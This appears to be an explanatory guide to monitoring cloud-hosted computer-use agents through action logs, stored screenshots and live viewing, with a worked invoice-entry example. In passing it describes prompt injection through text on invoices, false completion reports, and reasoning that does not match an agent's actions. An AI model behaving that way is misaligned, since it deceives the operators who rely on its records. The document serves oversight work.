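# Overseeing cloud-hosted AI agents that act on a user's computer: action logs, screenshots and live viewing

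## How an agent in the cloud operates a computer somewhere else

A cloud-hosted agent is an AI system whose model or control program runs on a provider's servers while its actions take effect on another computer. It operates that computer through the screen, much as a person does. The model receives an image of the desktop, picks out a button or text field, and sends back a click or some typing. Vendors call this "computer use". It mostly interests organisations whose software has no API (an interface that lets other programs read and write its data directly). For example, the relocation company Graebel had an in-house platform, Global Connect, with no API. According to Microsoft, Graebel's agent interprets relocation requests that arrive by email and processes them through the platform's screens.

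The products are recent. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* dates the preview for Windows desktop applications to September 2025 and the general release of computer use to May 2026.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys such an agent and is responsible for its runs. A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction until the agent stops. The user is the person whose computer, files or accounts the agent acts on.

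Suppose a small firm receives supplier invoices as PDFs and keeps its books in a desktop accounting program on an office PC. Each evening an agent opens the day's PDFs, types the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and tax into the program, and saves an entry for each invoice. The firm is the operator and the bookkeeper is the user. The bookkeeper has gone home by then, so this is an unattended run, meaning that nobody is watching it. This is an ordinary task for these tools. Microsoft's sample instructions for Copilot Studio include a web version, in which the agent copies data from an invoice PDF into an online form, and end with "Submit the invoice form, no confirmation needed."

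### Capture, reason, act

In its FAQ for the computer use tool, Microsoft divides the agent's work into perception, reasoning and action. The tool captures a screenshot, and the model reasons step by step about the current screen and its previous actions and screenshots. The model then chooses an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and the tool captures the screen again after that action. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user. For the invoice agent, one turn might begin with a screenshot of an empty entry form and end with a click in the supplier field. The next screenshot would show whether the list of suppliers had opened.

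The model controls the computer through a second program, the harness. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the harness's job as a loop. The harness sends the task to the model, receives a list of actions, carries them out in order, then captures the new screen and sends it to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic describes the same division of labour for its Claude models.

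The harness receives little more than a position for each click. An example in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* is a left click at coordinates 640, 60, and the instruction doesn't name the button there. If a pop-up has opened over the accounting program since the last screenshot, the click lands on the pop-up.

Both companies also let the model return several actions together. The invoice agent could click the amount field, type a figure, move to the date field and type the date before the model receives another screenshot. This saves time, but if the first click misses, the typing that follows goes into the wrong place, and the model can find out only afterwards. The model may also receive fewer screenshots than the number of actions it takes, which makes it harder to reconstruct a run from the screenshots later.

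In both arrangements below, the agent reasons in the cloud, while the accounting program and the saved entries stay on the office PC. The products differ in what connects the cloud to the PC and in how much of the remaining work happens on the provider's side.

### Copilot Studio on a machine the customer owns

Microsoft Copilot Studio is an online service for building agents, and computer use is a tool that a builder can add to an agent. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language and chooses a model and a target machine. In spring 2026, Microsoft listed OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the available models.

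The target computer can be a Windows machine that the customer owns and manages. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* explains how to prepare it. Someone installs Power Automate for desktop, Microsoft's automation software, along with the machine runtime, which connects the PC to the Power Automate cloud portal. They then sign in to the runtime app and register the machine to the environment where the agent will use it. The "Enable for computer use" switch in the machine's portal settings must also be on. An agent in Copilot Studio can then operate the PC with a virtual mouse and keyboard.

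A machine handles one run at a time. If a second request arrives during the invoice run, it gets the status "Queued" and starts when the first run has finished. The operator can see the order on the machine's "Run queue" page. A stuck run delays every run behind it until it ends. The queue helps with oversight because two agent runs sent to the same PC do not overlap. A new entry in the accounting program at 19:42 can therefore belong to only one of them.

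That reasoning fails if people use the PC at the same time. Microsoft recommends dedicating a machine to computer use so that nothing interrupts the runs, and isolating it from other work for security. A small firm with one office PC may not do this, and then the bookkeeper can make late corrections in the same hour that the agent makes entries, perhaps under the same login.

Microsoft considers computer use best suited to autonomous agents, which run in the background without a person interacting with them. Nobody is watching the evening invoice run, for example, whereas a conversational agent posts its reasoning messages and screenshots into the chat as it works, where the person who started the task can see them.

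### Claude Cowork through the desktop app

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a general assistant for multi-step office work, does far more of its work in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent loop and any code the agent writes run in an isolated sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic creates a new sandbox for each session and destroys it at the end. The sandbox cannot reach the customer's internal network. When the agent needs something on the user's computer, the request goes through a connection brokered by Anthropic to the Claude Desktop app on that computer, which provides access.

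The user chooses which folders to connect to Cowork, which checks each local tool call against the user's permissions before the call runs. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that when Claude needs a file for a task, it fetches a copy of only that file. The file's contents leave the PC because the processing takes place on Anthropic's servers.

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and clicks and types in desktop applications only as a last resort. The invoice run would probably use two routes. The PDFs would come through a connected folder, while the accounting program, which has no connector, would need the screen. The two routes have different safeguards. On the screen route, Claude asks the user for permission before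 it first works in an application. Anthropic states that no sandbox separates Claude from the applications on the desktop, so once the bookkeeper has approved the accounting program, the agent's clicks act on the real books.

The agent can operate the computer only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake. If the app closes or the computer goes to sleep, the session continues, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* notes, but it can no longer reach the machine. A session entering invoices could therefore show as active at nine in the evening even though it made its last entry in the books at seven. Scheduled tasks can have the same problem from the start, because they begin in the cloud whether or not any device is online.

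Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud, with no setting to keep them on the user's own computer. Computer use is available on those plans. Anthropic is gradually introducing it as a beta on Team and Enterprise plans, where an owner must turn it on. On these plans, it works only in the newer version of Claude that merges chat and Cowork, and not in tasks started with the separate "Cowork" option. Some older help pages still list computer use as unavailable on Team and Enterprise plans.

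Many companies install endpoint detection software, which records suspicious activity on their computers. Anthropic warns that this software cannot observe a Cowork cloud session, because the session runs outside the company's machines. The software may record what the desktop app does on the PC, but the company depends on the records that Anthropic makes available to see the agent's reasoning and its work in the sandbox.

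### Agents that stay on the provider's machines

Many agents work in a browser or virtual machine that the provider runs, not on a customer's computer. OpenAI has a separate developer guide for this setup. Copilot Studio offers a hosted browser that Microsoft manages outside the customer's own systems. The browser has no access to company resources or custom desktop applications, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production use. An error there can do less damage because the user's files and open logins are elsewhere. But the invoice agent could not do its job there, because it could not reach the accounting program.

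Cloud PC pools, which are groups of Windows machines that Microsoft hosts and the customer governs through its usual identity and device management, fall somewhere in between. The hard drives hold no one's personal files, but an agent with a work account can reach the organisation's Microsoft 365 and SharePoint data from there. *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) announced a preview that extends this reach by letting agents on hosted PCs open applications on a customer's own premises. The location of the machine is therefore only a rough guide to the risk, and an operator learns more by listing the files and accounts the agent can reach.

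### Why these runs need checking

In its June 2026 FAQ, Microsoft reports that its tool succeeds on about 80% of web tasks and about 35% of tasks in desktop applications. If the desktop figure held for the invoice task, about thirteen of twenty evening runs would go wrong.

Microsoft's FAQ does not specify the test tasks, the model or what counted as success for its published figures. The rates may well understate what a current agent can do, because Microsoft published almost the same numbers a year earlier, above 80% and around 35%, and added a choice of newer models between the two publications. An entry form that looks the same every day may also be easier than the average desktop task. An operator who wants a better estimate will have to measure the success rate on the actual accounting program.

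The kinds of failure that Microsoft lists are more informative than the rates, and several fit the invoice task closely:

- The same task can turn out differently when the screen's appearance or timing changes, so a faultless run on Monday does not guarantee Tuesday's.
- Dropdowns, date pickers and custom controls cause difficulty, and an accounting form has plenty of them.
- The agent can go into a loop or get stuck when the screen does not match what it expects.
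- Text on the screen can carry hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Invoices come from outside the firm, which makes them a possible carrier.

Some of these failures are easy to notice. If the agent gets stuck on the third invoice, the remaining entries are missing in the morning. A wrong supplier chosen from a dropdown, or €1,480 entered in place of €1,840, is much harder to spot because the result looks like any other entry. A single success rate counts both kinds of failure together.

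Microsoft also rules out using the tool for financial transactions, and Anthropic strongly advises against letting Claude manage financial accounts. An agent that only records invoices can still cause a wrong payment. If it enters a wrong amount and the firm draws up its payments from those records, the firm may pay that amount a few weeks later without anyone looking at the PDF again.

### What an overseer can look at

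Four things can tell the firm how the evening went.

An action log is a time-ordered record of what the agent did, such as clicks, keystrokes, tool calls and files touched. For one invoice, it might contain a click in the amount field and the figure the agent typed there, each with a timestamp. It records what the agent sent to the program, but the program may have responded unexpectedly.

Stored screenshots are images of the screen that the system saves during a run for a person to view later. Microsoft calls a sequence of them a session replay, which shows only the moments when a screenshot was taken. The screenshots, the action log and the agent's written reasoning together form the run record.

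A live view lets a person watch the agent's screen continuously during a run. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has something close to this for testing. It shows the builder a preview of the machine beside a step-by-step log, with a button that stops the test at once. Only a live view lets someone see a wrong figure on the screen before the agent saves it. An event stream sends log entries to a monitoring system as they occur, but it doesn't include a picture of the screen.

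Machine state is what is actually on the computer or in its applications after a run, such as saved files and database entries. Here it is the entries in the accounting program, which the bookkeeper can compare with the PDFs. That comparison can expose a false completion report, which is an agent's statement that a task is done when it is not. To find out how a wrong entry came about, the bookkeeper has to go back to the run record.

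## Setting up the action log

A good action log lets the bookkeeper trace a wrong entry in the accounts back to the step that produced it. The fictional extract below covers one invoice from the evening run. The invoice is for €1,840, but the new entry in the accounting program reads €1,480.

| Time | Action | Coordinates | Application | Account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:42:07 | Double-click | 305, 412 | File Explorer | invoice-agent | Done |
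| 19:42:31 | Click | 412, 238 | Accounting program | invoice-agent | Done |
| 19:42:36 | Type "Harlow Supplies" | – | Accounting program | invoice-agent | Done |
| 19:42:44 | Click | 412, 371 | Accounting program | invoice-agent | Done |
| 19:42:47 | Type "1480.00" | – | Accounting program | invoice-agent | Done |
| 19:43:02 | Click | 918, 640 | Accounting program | invoice-agent | Done |

### What each field is for

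The times put the actions in order and connect them to other records. If the accounting program records when each entry was saved, the bookkeeper can trace the incorrect entry to the click at 19:43:02. Cloud services often record times in UTC, so in winter a firm in Madrid may find its 19:43 entry logged at 18:43. A ten-minute gap between two clicks is also worth checking, because the agent may have been stuck.

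The action type shows which actions could have changed the books. Typing and saving change them, but opening a PDF doesn't, so a reviewer who is short of time can go straight to the typing and saving rows. The field is far more useful if it includes the typed text. Here, the text shows that the agent sent the wrong figure, so the program didn't garble a correct one.

The reviewer needs a screenshot to see what the agent clicked at a given set of coordinates, but twenty clicks on the same spot suggest a loop even without one. The application field shows whether the agent used programs other than the two or three it needs. If the agent opened the email program right after a supplier's PDF, the firm should suspect prompt injection.

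The account field distinguishes the agent's work from the bookkeeper's only if they have different logins. In this extract, "Done" in the result field means only that the harness carried out the click or the typing.

A log can include every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper therefore measures both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required fields kept for each action. A log of the invoice run that read "click, type, click, type" would score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second.

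Missing fields can also make it impossible to tell whether the agent followed a rule. Suppose the firm lets the agent save entries only under its own account. Without the account column, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had complied, however many events the log held. Nian and colleagues prove that the same is true of any rule that depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry. It therefore makes sense for the firm to write down its rules before choosing the log fields.

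The log should also keep failed and blocked attempts. Without them, an invoice entry that the agent saved on the first try looks the same as one it saved after the program twice refused a duplicate invoice number.

### What Copilot Studio records

Copilot Studio can keep three records of a run, and each has its own settings.

The basic record is a transcript, opened from the agent's Activity page. Microsoft describes it as a step-by-step log with reasoning messages and screenshots for each action. According to Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open this history. The bookkeeper, who would recognise a wrong supplier at once, may therefore have to ask the owner for help.

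A fuller log goes to Dataverse, the database behind Microsoft's business-application platform. Dataverse storage is on by default when an administrator turns on computer use, but Microsoft tells administrators to check that the environment allows Copilot Studio to save conversation transcripts there. For each step, the log records the action type, coordinates, time and user context. For the whole run, it records the instructions and inputs, the duration, the number of actions, the machine's name and login, the websites and applications the agent opened, the credentials it used, and how often it turned to a human. A reviewer can export the log and read it offline.

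The list of fields does not mention the text the agent typed or the result of each action. The firm should enter one test invoice and see whether the amount appears anywhere in the export. If it doesn't, the bookkeeper will have to read the amount from a screenshot.

An administrator can reduce the Dataverse log from "All data" to "Data without screenshots" or "Minimal". The two reduced levels currently store the same data, but Microsoft warns that "Minimal" may change in a future release. A firm that chooses "Minimal" now could lose fields later without changing any settings. The logs also take up paid storage, and Dataverse deletes them after seven days unless someone changes the period.

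The optional third record is a feed to Microsoft Purview, a compliance service where organisations search audit logs across their Microsoft products. Once an administrator turns on "Send audit logs to Microsoft Purview", the run logs appear there under the activity name CUAOperation.

Changing the settings for one record does not necessarily affect the others. If an administrator turns off Dataverse storage, the basic transcript remains. The "Minimal" level removes screenshots from the Dataverse log but not from the transcript, which matters to anyone who chose it for privacy. The Purview switch is independent of the level of detail and the retention period in Dataverse.

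Purview also receives administrative events, such as the publication of a new version of an agent. Microsoft collects these by default. They can help show who changed the invoice agent's settings, but not what the agent clicked. Even documented events can be missing from the log. Knowles (2026) found in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that the product had failed to record several kinds for weeks.

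### What Cowork records

Cowork has two channels, an event stream and a store of session transcripts. Small firms on a Pro or Max plan have access to neither and must rely on the session history in the user's Claude account.

The event stream uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting data about running software, and is available on Team and Enterprise plans. Cowork sends events as they occur to a server run by the organisation, called a collector. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events cover prompts, tool calls, connected folders, approvals and refusals, and requests to the model along with any errors. All events from one prompt share an identifier, so an overseer can retrieve them together.

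By default, these events carry only metadata. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the event for a finished tool call includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether a user or an existing setting approved it. For the fifth row of the extract, the firm might learn that a tool ran at 19:42:47 and succeeded after 300 milliseconds, but it would not learn the amount.

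To get the amount, an administrator has to turn on content capture, a policy called `otlpContentCapture` that they deploy to each computer running Claude Desktop. It offers five categories: the user's prompts, Claude's responses, tool inputs, tool outputs, and the full requests to and responses from the model. Tool inputs matter most for the invoice run because they include the arguments of each call.

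If nobody has set the policy, current versions of Claude Desktop send only metadata, but some older versions send prompts, responses and tool inputs. An administrator can prevent this by setting the policy to an empty list. Anthropic notes that the events still include the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, so the collector would receive any client or employee names in those paths.

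Content capture works only for Cowork sessions that the user starts in Claude Desktop, whether they run on the computer or in the cloud. Three other kinds of session carry metadata only, whatever the policy:

- scheduled tasks that run in the cloud;
- sessions that a user starts on the web or in the mobile app;
- chats that Claude moves into the cloud, in the version that merges chat and Cowork.

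The evening invoice run is a scheduled task. If it runs in the cloud, its events will never contain the amount, so the firm needs the transcripts.

An organisation's reviewers can retrieve transcripts from Anthropic's servers through the Compliance API, which requires an Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's responses, and the tool calls with their results. The API cuts each tool input and result at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* states that each record also identifies the user by a verified ID and email address.

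The transcripts leave out images and the model's thinking. A reviewer of the invoice run could find the tool call that typed "1480.00", but not the screenshot the model was responding to or the reasoning that came before the call. Copilot Studio's basic transcript includes more of this information.

The right transcript can be hard to find. Each run of a scheduled Cowork task appears as a separate session without the task's name or schedule, so the reviewer has to recognise the invoice run by its start time or content. For Team and Enterprise customers, computer use is available only in the merged version of Claude. Conversations in that version come through the part of the API for chats, so a reviewer who searches only the Cowork sessions could miss them.

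### Turning the log on before the first run

Early users of Cowork had no such records. When Anthropic released it as a research preview on 12 January 2026, audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not cover it, and the conversation history stayed on the user's computer. Syracuse University's February 2026 notice, *Claude Cowork*, gives this gap as the most critical reason for keeping the product disabled across the university. It quotes Anthropic's advice to customers who need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

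When Cowork became generally available on 9 April, the Compliance API still did not include its transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the API's first coverage of Cowork to 3 August, for sessions from the web and mobile apps. The API added sessions on users' own machines on 11 August, and its coverage of Cowork left beta on 26 August.

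The new coverage of sessions on users' machines starts only when capture begins for the organisation. Anthropic does not list sessions that ended earlier, and the record of a session already running starts with the first captured call. Capture also requires the organisation to have turned on the Compliance API. Anthropic's training material for administrators therefore advises them to set up recording before anyone gets access.

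Nian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a more general argument. After a run, an investigator can combine whatever evidence survives but cannot add a field that the system never captured. They also report experiments on recovering information without logs. A method identified which of several agents had produced each part of a text with 82 to 87% accuracy, but it relied on a hidden statistical signal that the system had put into the text during writing, so it also had to be set up in advance.

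Without a log, the bookkeeper could still correct the wrong amount from the PDF, but would not know which other entries to suspect.

A log can be switched on and still miss cloud sessions. Events from Cowork's cloud sessions come from Anthropic's servers, so the collector must be reachable from the public internet at a secure web address that meets several conditions. According to Anthropic, if the address fails one of them, an administrator can still save the settings, and sessions on users' computers can still send events, but cloud sessions send none. An administrator who tested the log with a session on the office PC would see events arrive and might conclude that the evening runs were covered too. The test should therefore be a scheduled run with a dummy invoice, and someone should check for its entries everywhere the firm expects them. The test has to begin after the last settings change,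 because Cowork loads its settings when a session starts.

Protection against tampering also has to be in place from the start. Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels:

1. Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
2. The system accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
3. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that a change breaks the chain.
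4. The entries also carry a digital signature that an outsider can check.

Checking each tool call and writing a signed, chained record of it adds little delay. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, a program that did both added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A small firm is unlikely to build such a program itself, but it can at least prevent the agent's account and the person who configures the agent from editing the stored logs.

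### What a log cannot establish

The last row of the extract is a click at 918, 640, where the accounting program normally has its Save button, but the agent may not have clicked Save. A pop-up may have covered the button, the window may have moved, or the button may have been greyed out because a required field was empty.

In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) trace this problem to many computer-use agents choosing a target, clicking it and checking the effect in a single step. If the step fails, the cause could be an outdated screenshot, the wrong target, a coordinate conversion error, keyboard focus in another field, or a program that did not respond. In *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale* (2026), Microsoft promises that screenshots and action logs will show exactly what the agent saw and did when an update goes wrong. A screenshot does show a pop-up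 if the system captured it at the right moment. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a picture of the word "Send" usually does not show whether it belongs to a working button.

The log can have better entries because operating systems already describe their controls to screen readers. The recorder behind the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), which captures people's work at a computer, saves the window title, the control under the pointer and the control with keyboard focus. With these fields, the last row could read "Save button, entry form". Liu and colleagues built a tool that gives agents this kind of information and logs which control the agent chose, how it acted and what changed afterwards. On a set of Mac tasks, the tool raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent from 41.1% to 50.0%. The test did not measure whether reviewers could diagnose failures more easily, and the tool's Windows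 support is still at an early stage. Some programs, which may well include an old accounting package, also describe their controls badly or not at all.

Even a click on the right button may not have the intended effect. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), a study of scientific tools, defines a failure as silent when the call appears successful, the returned information is inadequate for the task, and nothing alerts the agent or the user to this. Similarly, the accounting program might close the form after the agent clicks Save but file the entry as a draft, and the log would still read "Done".

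A warning in the log helps only if the agent acts on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that were warned about a suspect result, often mentioned the warning, and gave a number anyway. After the warning, 70.1% of the answers were wrong. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The invoice firm could similarly tell its agent to report "could not confirm" when it sees no sign that an entry has been saved.

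A reviewer can read the agent's written reasoning to look for why it typed the wrong amount, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against trusting it too readily, because reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. The paper counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they relate.

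Models often fall short of this. In one kind of test, researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models did so in only 1 to 20% of cases, and an evaluation of twelve models with publicly available weights in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9%. These figures come from questions and answers, not office software, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes earlier work in which faithfulness varied with the task as well as the model. They therefore don't give an error rate for the invoice agent's reasoning, but they are reason enough not to assume that its reasoning accurately explains its actions.

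Agents that operate a screen can also reason correctly and then do something else. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) compared the reasoning and actions of agents that use mobile phones and found that mismatches were common, though less so in larger models. Even in strong models, the usual mismatch was sound reasoning followed by a wrong action.

The bookkeeper can use such a mismatch to work out where the error probably occurred. If the reasoning gives the amount as €1,840 and the log shows the agent typed "1480.00", the agent probably read the PDF correctly and made the mistake when filling in the form. If the reasoning also gives €1,480, the agent more likely misread the PDF, and the bookkeeper should check other invoices with the same layout.

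## Storing screenshots of the run

A log entry can be correct and still not show that the result was wrong, because it records what the agent sent, not what the accounting program did with it. For another Harlow Supplies invoice from the same evening, the log shows a click in the supplier field at 19:51:12, the typed text "Harlow Supplies" at 19:51:15 and the Tab key at 19:51:17, all marked "Done". The name matches the PDF, so a reviewer with only the log would not check further.

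But the firm also buys from Harlow Supplies Hire, a separate company that rents out equipment. The program lists matching suppliers as the agent types, with the most recently used one at the top, and pressing Tab accepts the top one. The next screenshot shows "Harlow Supplies Hire" in the supplier field.

Microsoft recommends storing screenshots for cases where a team can't tell whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or encountered a hidden pop-up. The Harlow error had a different cause, because the program filled in another company even though the agent read the name correctly and used the right field.

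Many known failures in these agents produce no error message. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures across 40 open-source agents. In 119 of those failures, the software did the wrong thing without stopping or reporting an error. The sample consists of known defects, so it doesn't show how often agents fail, but it suggests that reviewers can't rely on error messages to find failures.

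This evidence would be missing from Cowork's transcripts, which leave out images, but not from Copilot Studio's.

### Before the action or after it

A screenshot from before an action shows the information the model had, and one from after it shows what happened. To learn why the agent typed €1,480, the bookkeeper needs the image of the PDF that the model received. An image from after the typing shows whether the figure reached the amount field.

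In the simplest version of the loop, the screenshot that shows the effect of one action is also the one the model uses to choose the next. If the system files each screenshot with the action the model chose from it, the result of action 12 appears beside action 13, and the system has no later action to file the final result with. In the invoice run, the final action may well be a click on Save.

The firm can check whether its screenshots were taken before or after each action by opening the step in its dummy invoice run that typed the amount. If the amount field is still empty in the screenshot, it was taken before the typing.

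A screenshot taken before a click may be out of date by the time the click arrives. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested agents on screens that keep changing while the model works. In one test, the agent had to click a moving balloon. It chose the right spot in its screenshot but missed by 84 pixels because the balloon had moved.

Another test used a notification that disappears. In two runs, 400 milliseconds passed between the agent's latest image and its click, and both clicks failed. In the first run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click. In the second, it vanished before the agent committed, but the latest image still showed it. The images from both runs would look the same to a reviewer. Chen and Wang could tell the runs apart only because their test software also recorded when the notification disappeared. An accounting form moves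 less than a balloon, but a supplier list that is still loading can shift by a row just before the agent clicks.

A screenshot can also show the right button without showing what will receive the click. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that typed a WhatsApp greeting and tried to click the send button. The agent's own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message never went out. The button looked ready in the screenshot from before the click, but one taken afterwards would presumably have shown the greeting still in the text box.

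A reviewer can therefore learn more from comparing the two images than from either alone. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a memory system for agents in which a model makes this comparison after each step and labels the step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. The model may choose "succeeded" only if the expected result is visible in the later image or other evidence proves it. It chooses "pending" when the screen still seems to be settling. The bookkeeper could apply the same rule to the Save button and not treat an entry form that looks unchanged after the click as evidence that the entry was saved.

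### What the pictures miss

Agents typically take one screenshot every three to five seconds (Li and Shi, 2026, *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*). Each screenshot is taken at the end of a step, so a message that opens and closes between screenshots doesn't appear in any stored image. Suppose the agent clicks Save, and the accounting program shows "Duplicate invoice number" for two seconds between screenshots before clearing the form. The stored images would show a completed form followed by an empty one, just as they would after a successful save.

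More frequent capture closes part of this gap. Li and Shi built a tool that samples the screen about three times a second and gives the agent up to five extra images per step. It skips a sample if less than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last image it kept. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, 1% is about 20,700 pixels. An error message measuring 300 × 80 pixels would exceed that threshold, but a change from 1840 to 1480 in the amount field affects only a few hundred pixels, so the tool would skip it. An operator who used this method for stored screenshots would catch more pop-ups but could still miss a changed figure.

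The images also leave out anything the agent would have had to scroll to see. Shao and colleagues found that the web agent SeeAct overlooked a table column because it was off to the side. The agent repeatedly concluded that no match existed and gave up. Its screenshots would seem to support that conclusion. The same problem arises when an invoice's total is on the second page, and the bookkeeper has to open the PDF to notice the problem.

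Some screenshots are taken before the screen has finished updating. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) notes that common test environments for these agents use a fixed pause after every action. If the program needs longer than that, the screenshot shows the old screen. In 8 of the 40 agents that Shao and colleagues studied, the software reported progress or captured the screen before it had settled. One agent, cua, reported a key press as successful while the operating system was still drawing the result, so the next observation reflected the earlier state. A reviewer could take such a screenshot as proof that a click on Save had failed. The agent could make the same mistake, click Save again and create a duplicate entry.

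*Lost in Recovery* reproduces a prompt that allows for slow programs by advising the EvoCUA agent to wait and take successive screenshots if a window doesn't open. Its runs may therefore contain several nearly identical images, and the last is the one to check. The labelling rules in *HANSEL* (2026), which deals with checking the work of web agents, exclude blank pages and pages that failed to load from the evidence for an answer. A reviewer of the invoice run should likewise treat a screenshot of a half-loaded form as missing.

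Other changes never appear on the agent's screen. The accounting program may close the form normally but fail to send the entry to its server a minute later, or a colleague may edit the entry from another PC. In both cases, the screenshots accurately show what was on the screen but don't match the books.

Taking a screenshot can interfere with the task. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that opened a dropdown list, but its screenshot tool closed the list before the agent could choose from it, so the agent started again. The stored images would look as though the list had never opened.

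### Session replay and the three log levels

Copilot Studio's session replay is a series of these screenshots that a reviewer can step through. To open it, the reviewer selects the computer use action in the agent's activity map. The replay appears in a side panel beside the advanced log, with separate totals for actions and screenshots. If a run has 60 actions but only 22 screenshots, the agent probably sent several actions at a time, and the reviewer can't see the result of each one.

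Whether the replay contains any pictures depends on the verbosity level that an administrator chooses for the advanced log in Dataverse.

| Verbosity level | Advanced log | Pictures in session replay | Ordinary transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data (default) | Complete | Yes | Includes screenshots |
| Data without screenshots | Complete except for images | No | Includes screenshots |
| Minimal | Currently the same as "Data without screenshots" | No | Includes screenshots |

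A firm that chooses "Data without screenshots" for privacy therefore gives up its replay and still stores pictures of the bookkeeper's screen.

A separate setting controls whether Dataverse saves conversation transcripts. Microsoft warns that saving can continue for up to 24 hours after an administrator turns the setting off, and that some dashboards may stop working. Transcripts from before the change remain available until the end of their retention period, which an administrator can set. But Microsoft's instructions for the advanced log require this setting to be on, so an operator may be unable to keep the detailed text log without also keeping pictures in the transcripts. After the dummy invoice run, the firm should look for images on the agent's Activity page as well as in the replay.

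Another setting keeps the transcripts in storage but stops agent owners and editors from viewing or downloading them in Copilot Studio. Fewer people can then see the images, but the person who needs them to investigate an error may be among those blocked.

### How much space the images need

The storage needed depends on the number of images, their size and how long the operator keeps them. Suppose an operator stores 60 images per run at 400 KB each. One run then takes 24 MB, and 200 runs a day take 4.8 GB.

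Sixty screenshots is a reasonable allowance for an evening with many invoices, but a short task will need far fewer. For comparison, the 241 agent runs in *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contain 4,080 screenshots, about 17 per run.

Text takes up very little space by comparison. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) estimated 512 bytes per record, or about half a megabyte per thousand records, and measured an average of 524 bytes with their own logging software. These records consist mostly of identifiers, labels and cryptographic fingerprints that point to fuller content stored elsewhere. A log that includes the agent's reasoning will be larger.

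The table assumes one such text record per image and counts six months as 183 days.

| Period | Images, 200 runs a day | Text records, 200 runs a day | Images, one run a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.8 GB | 6.3 MB | 24 MB |
| One week | 34 GB | 44 MB | 168 MB |
| Six months | 880 GB | 1.2 GB | 4.4 GB |

The small firm with one run each evening has little reason to give up screenshots to save storage. The retention period matters a great deal for the operator with 200 runs a day, whose total levels off at about 34 GB under Dataverse's default of seven days. If Copilot Studio stores the transcript images separately from the replay images, the transcript images take up additional space until their own retention period ends.

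Smaller images help only if the numbers in them remain legible. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in which a MacBook screen of 3456 × 2234 pixels is reduced to an image of roughly 1372 × 887, less than a sixth of the pixels. A digit 20 pixels high on the screen becomes 8 pixels high in the image, and a reviewer may struggle to tell an 8 from a 3. Anthropic advises enlarging text in the application if Claude can't read it, which would help the reviewer too.

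Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only a cropped area of the screen, or only the parts that changed since the previous image. A crop around the supplier field would have revealed the Harlow error, but it would have missed a warning at the top of the window. Storing only the changes makes each image depend on earlier ones, so losing one file can make several others unreadable.

Deleting the screenshots is more serious than deleting some other parts of a run record. Shah and Kathrotia point out that software can often retrieve a command's output later, but it can't recapture a screen that has since changed. Without the screenshot, the bookkeeper can still reopen the PDF and the saved entry but can't see the form as it looked at 19:51.

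### Other people's information in the pictures

A screenshot captures everything visible on the screen, while an action log records only what the agent did. Anthropic warns that Claude can see any information on the screen, including private information about other people. On the office PC, that could be an employee's message about sick leave, a list of customers behind the entry form or a password in an open note. The agent needs none of these, but anyone who can open the run record can read them if they appear in a stored screenshot.

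Copilot Studio partly solves the problem of passwords by letting an operator store them in the tool, which enters them at sign-in prompts. Microsoft states that the model never sees them. This works with most Windows programs, but Microsoft says it may not support some, including Java applications and virtualised environments such as Citrix. If the accounting program is one of these, someone may be tempted to put the password in the agent's instructions. The advanced log stores those instructions as text, so removing the screenshots would not remove the password.

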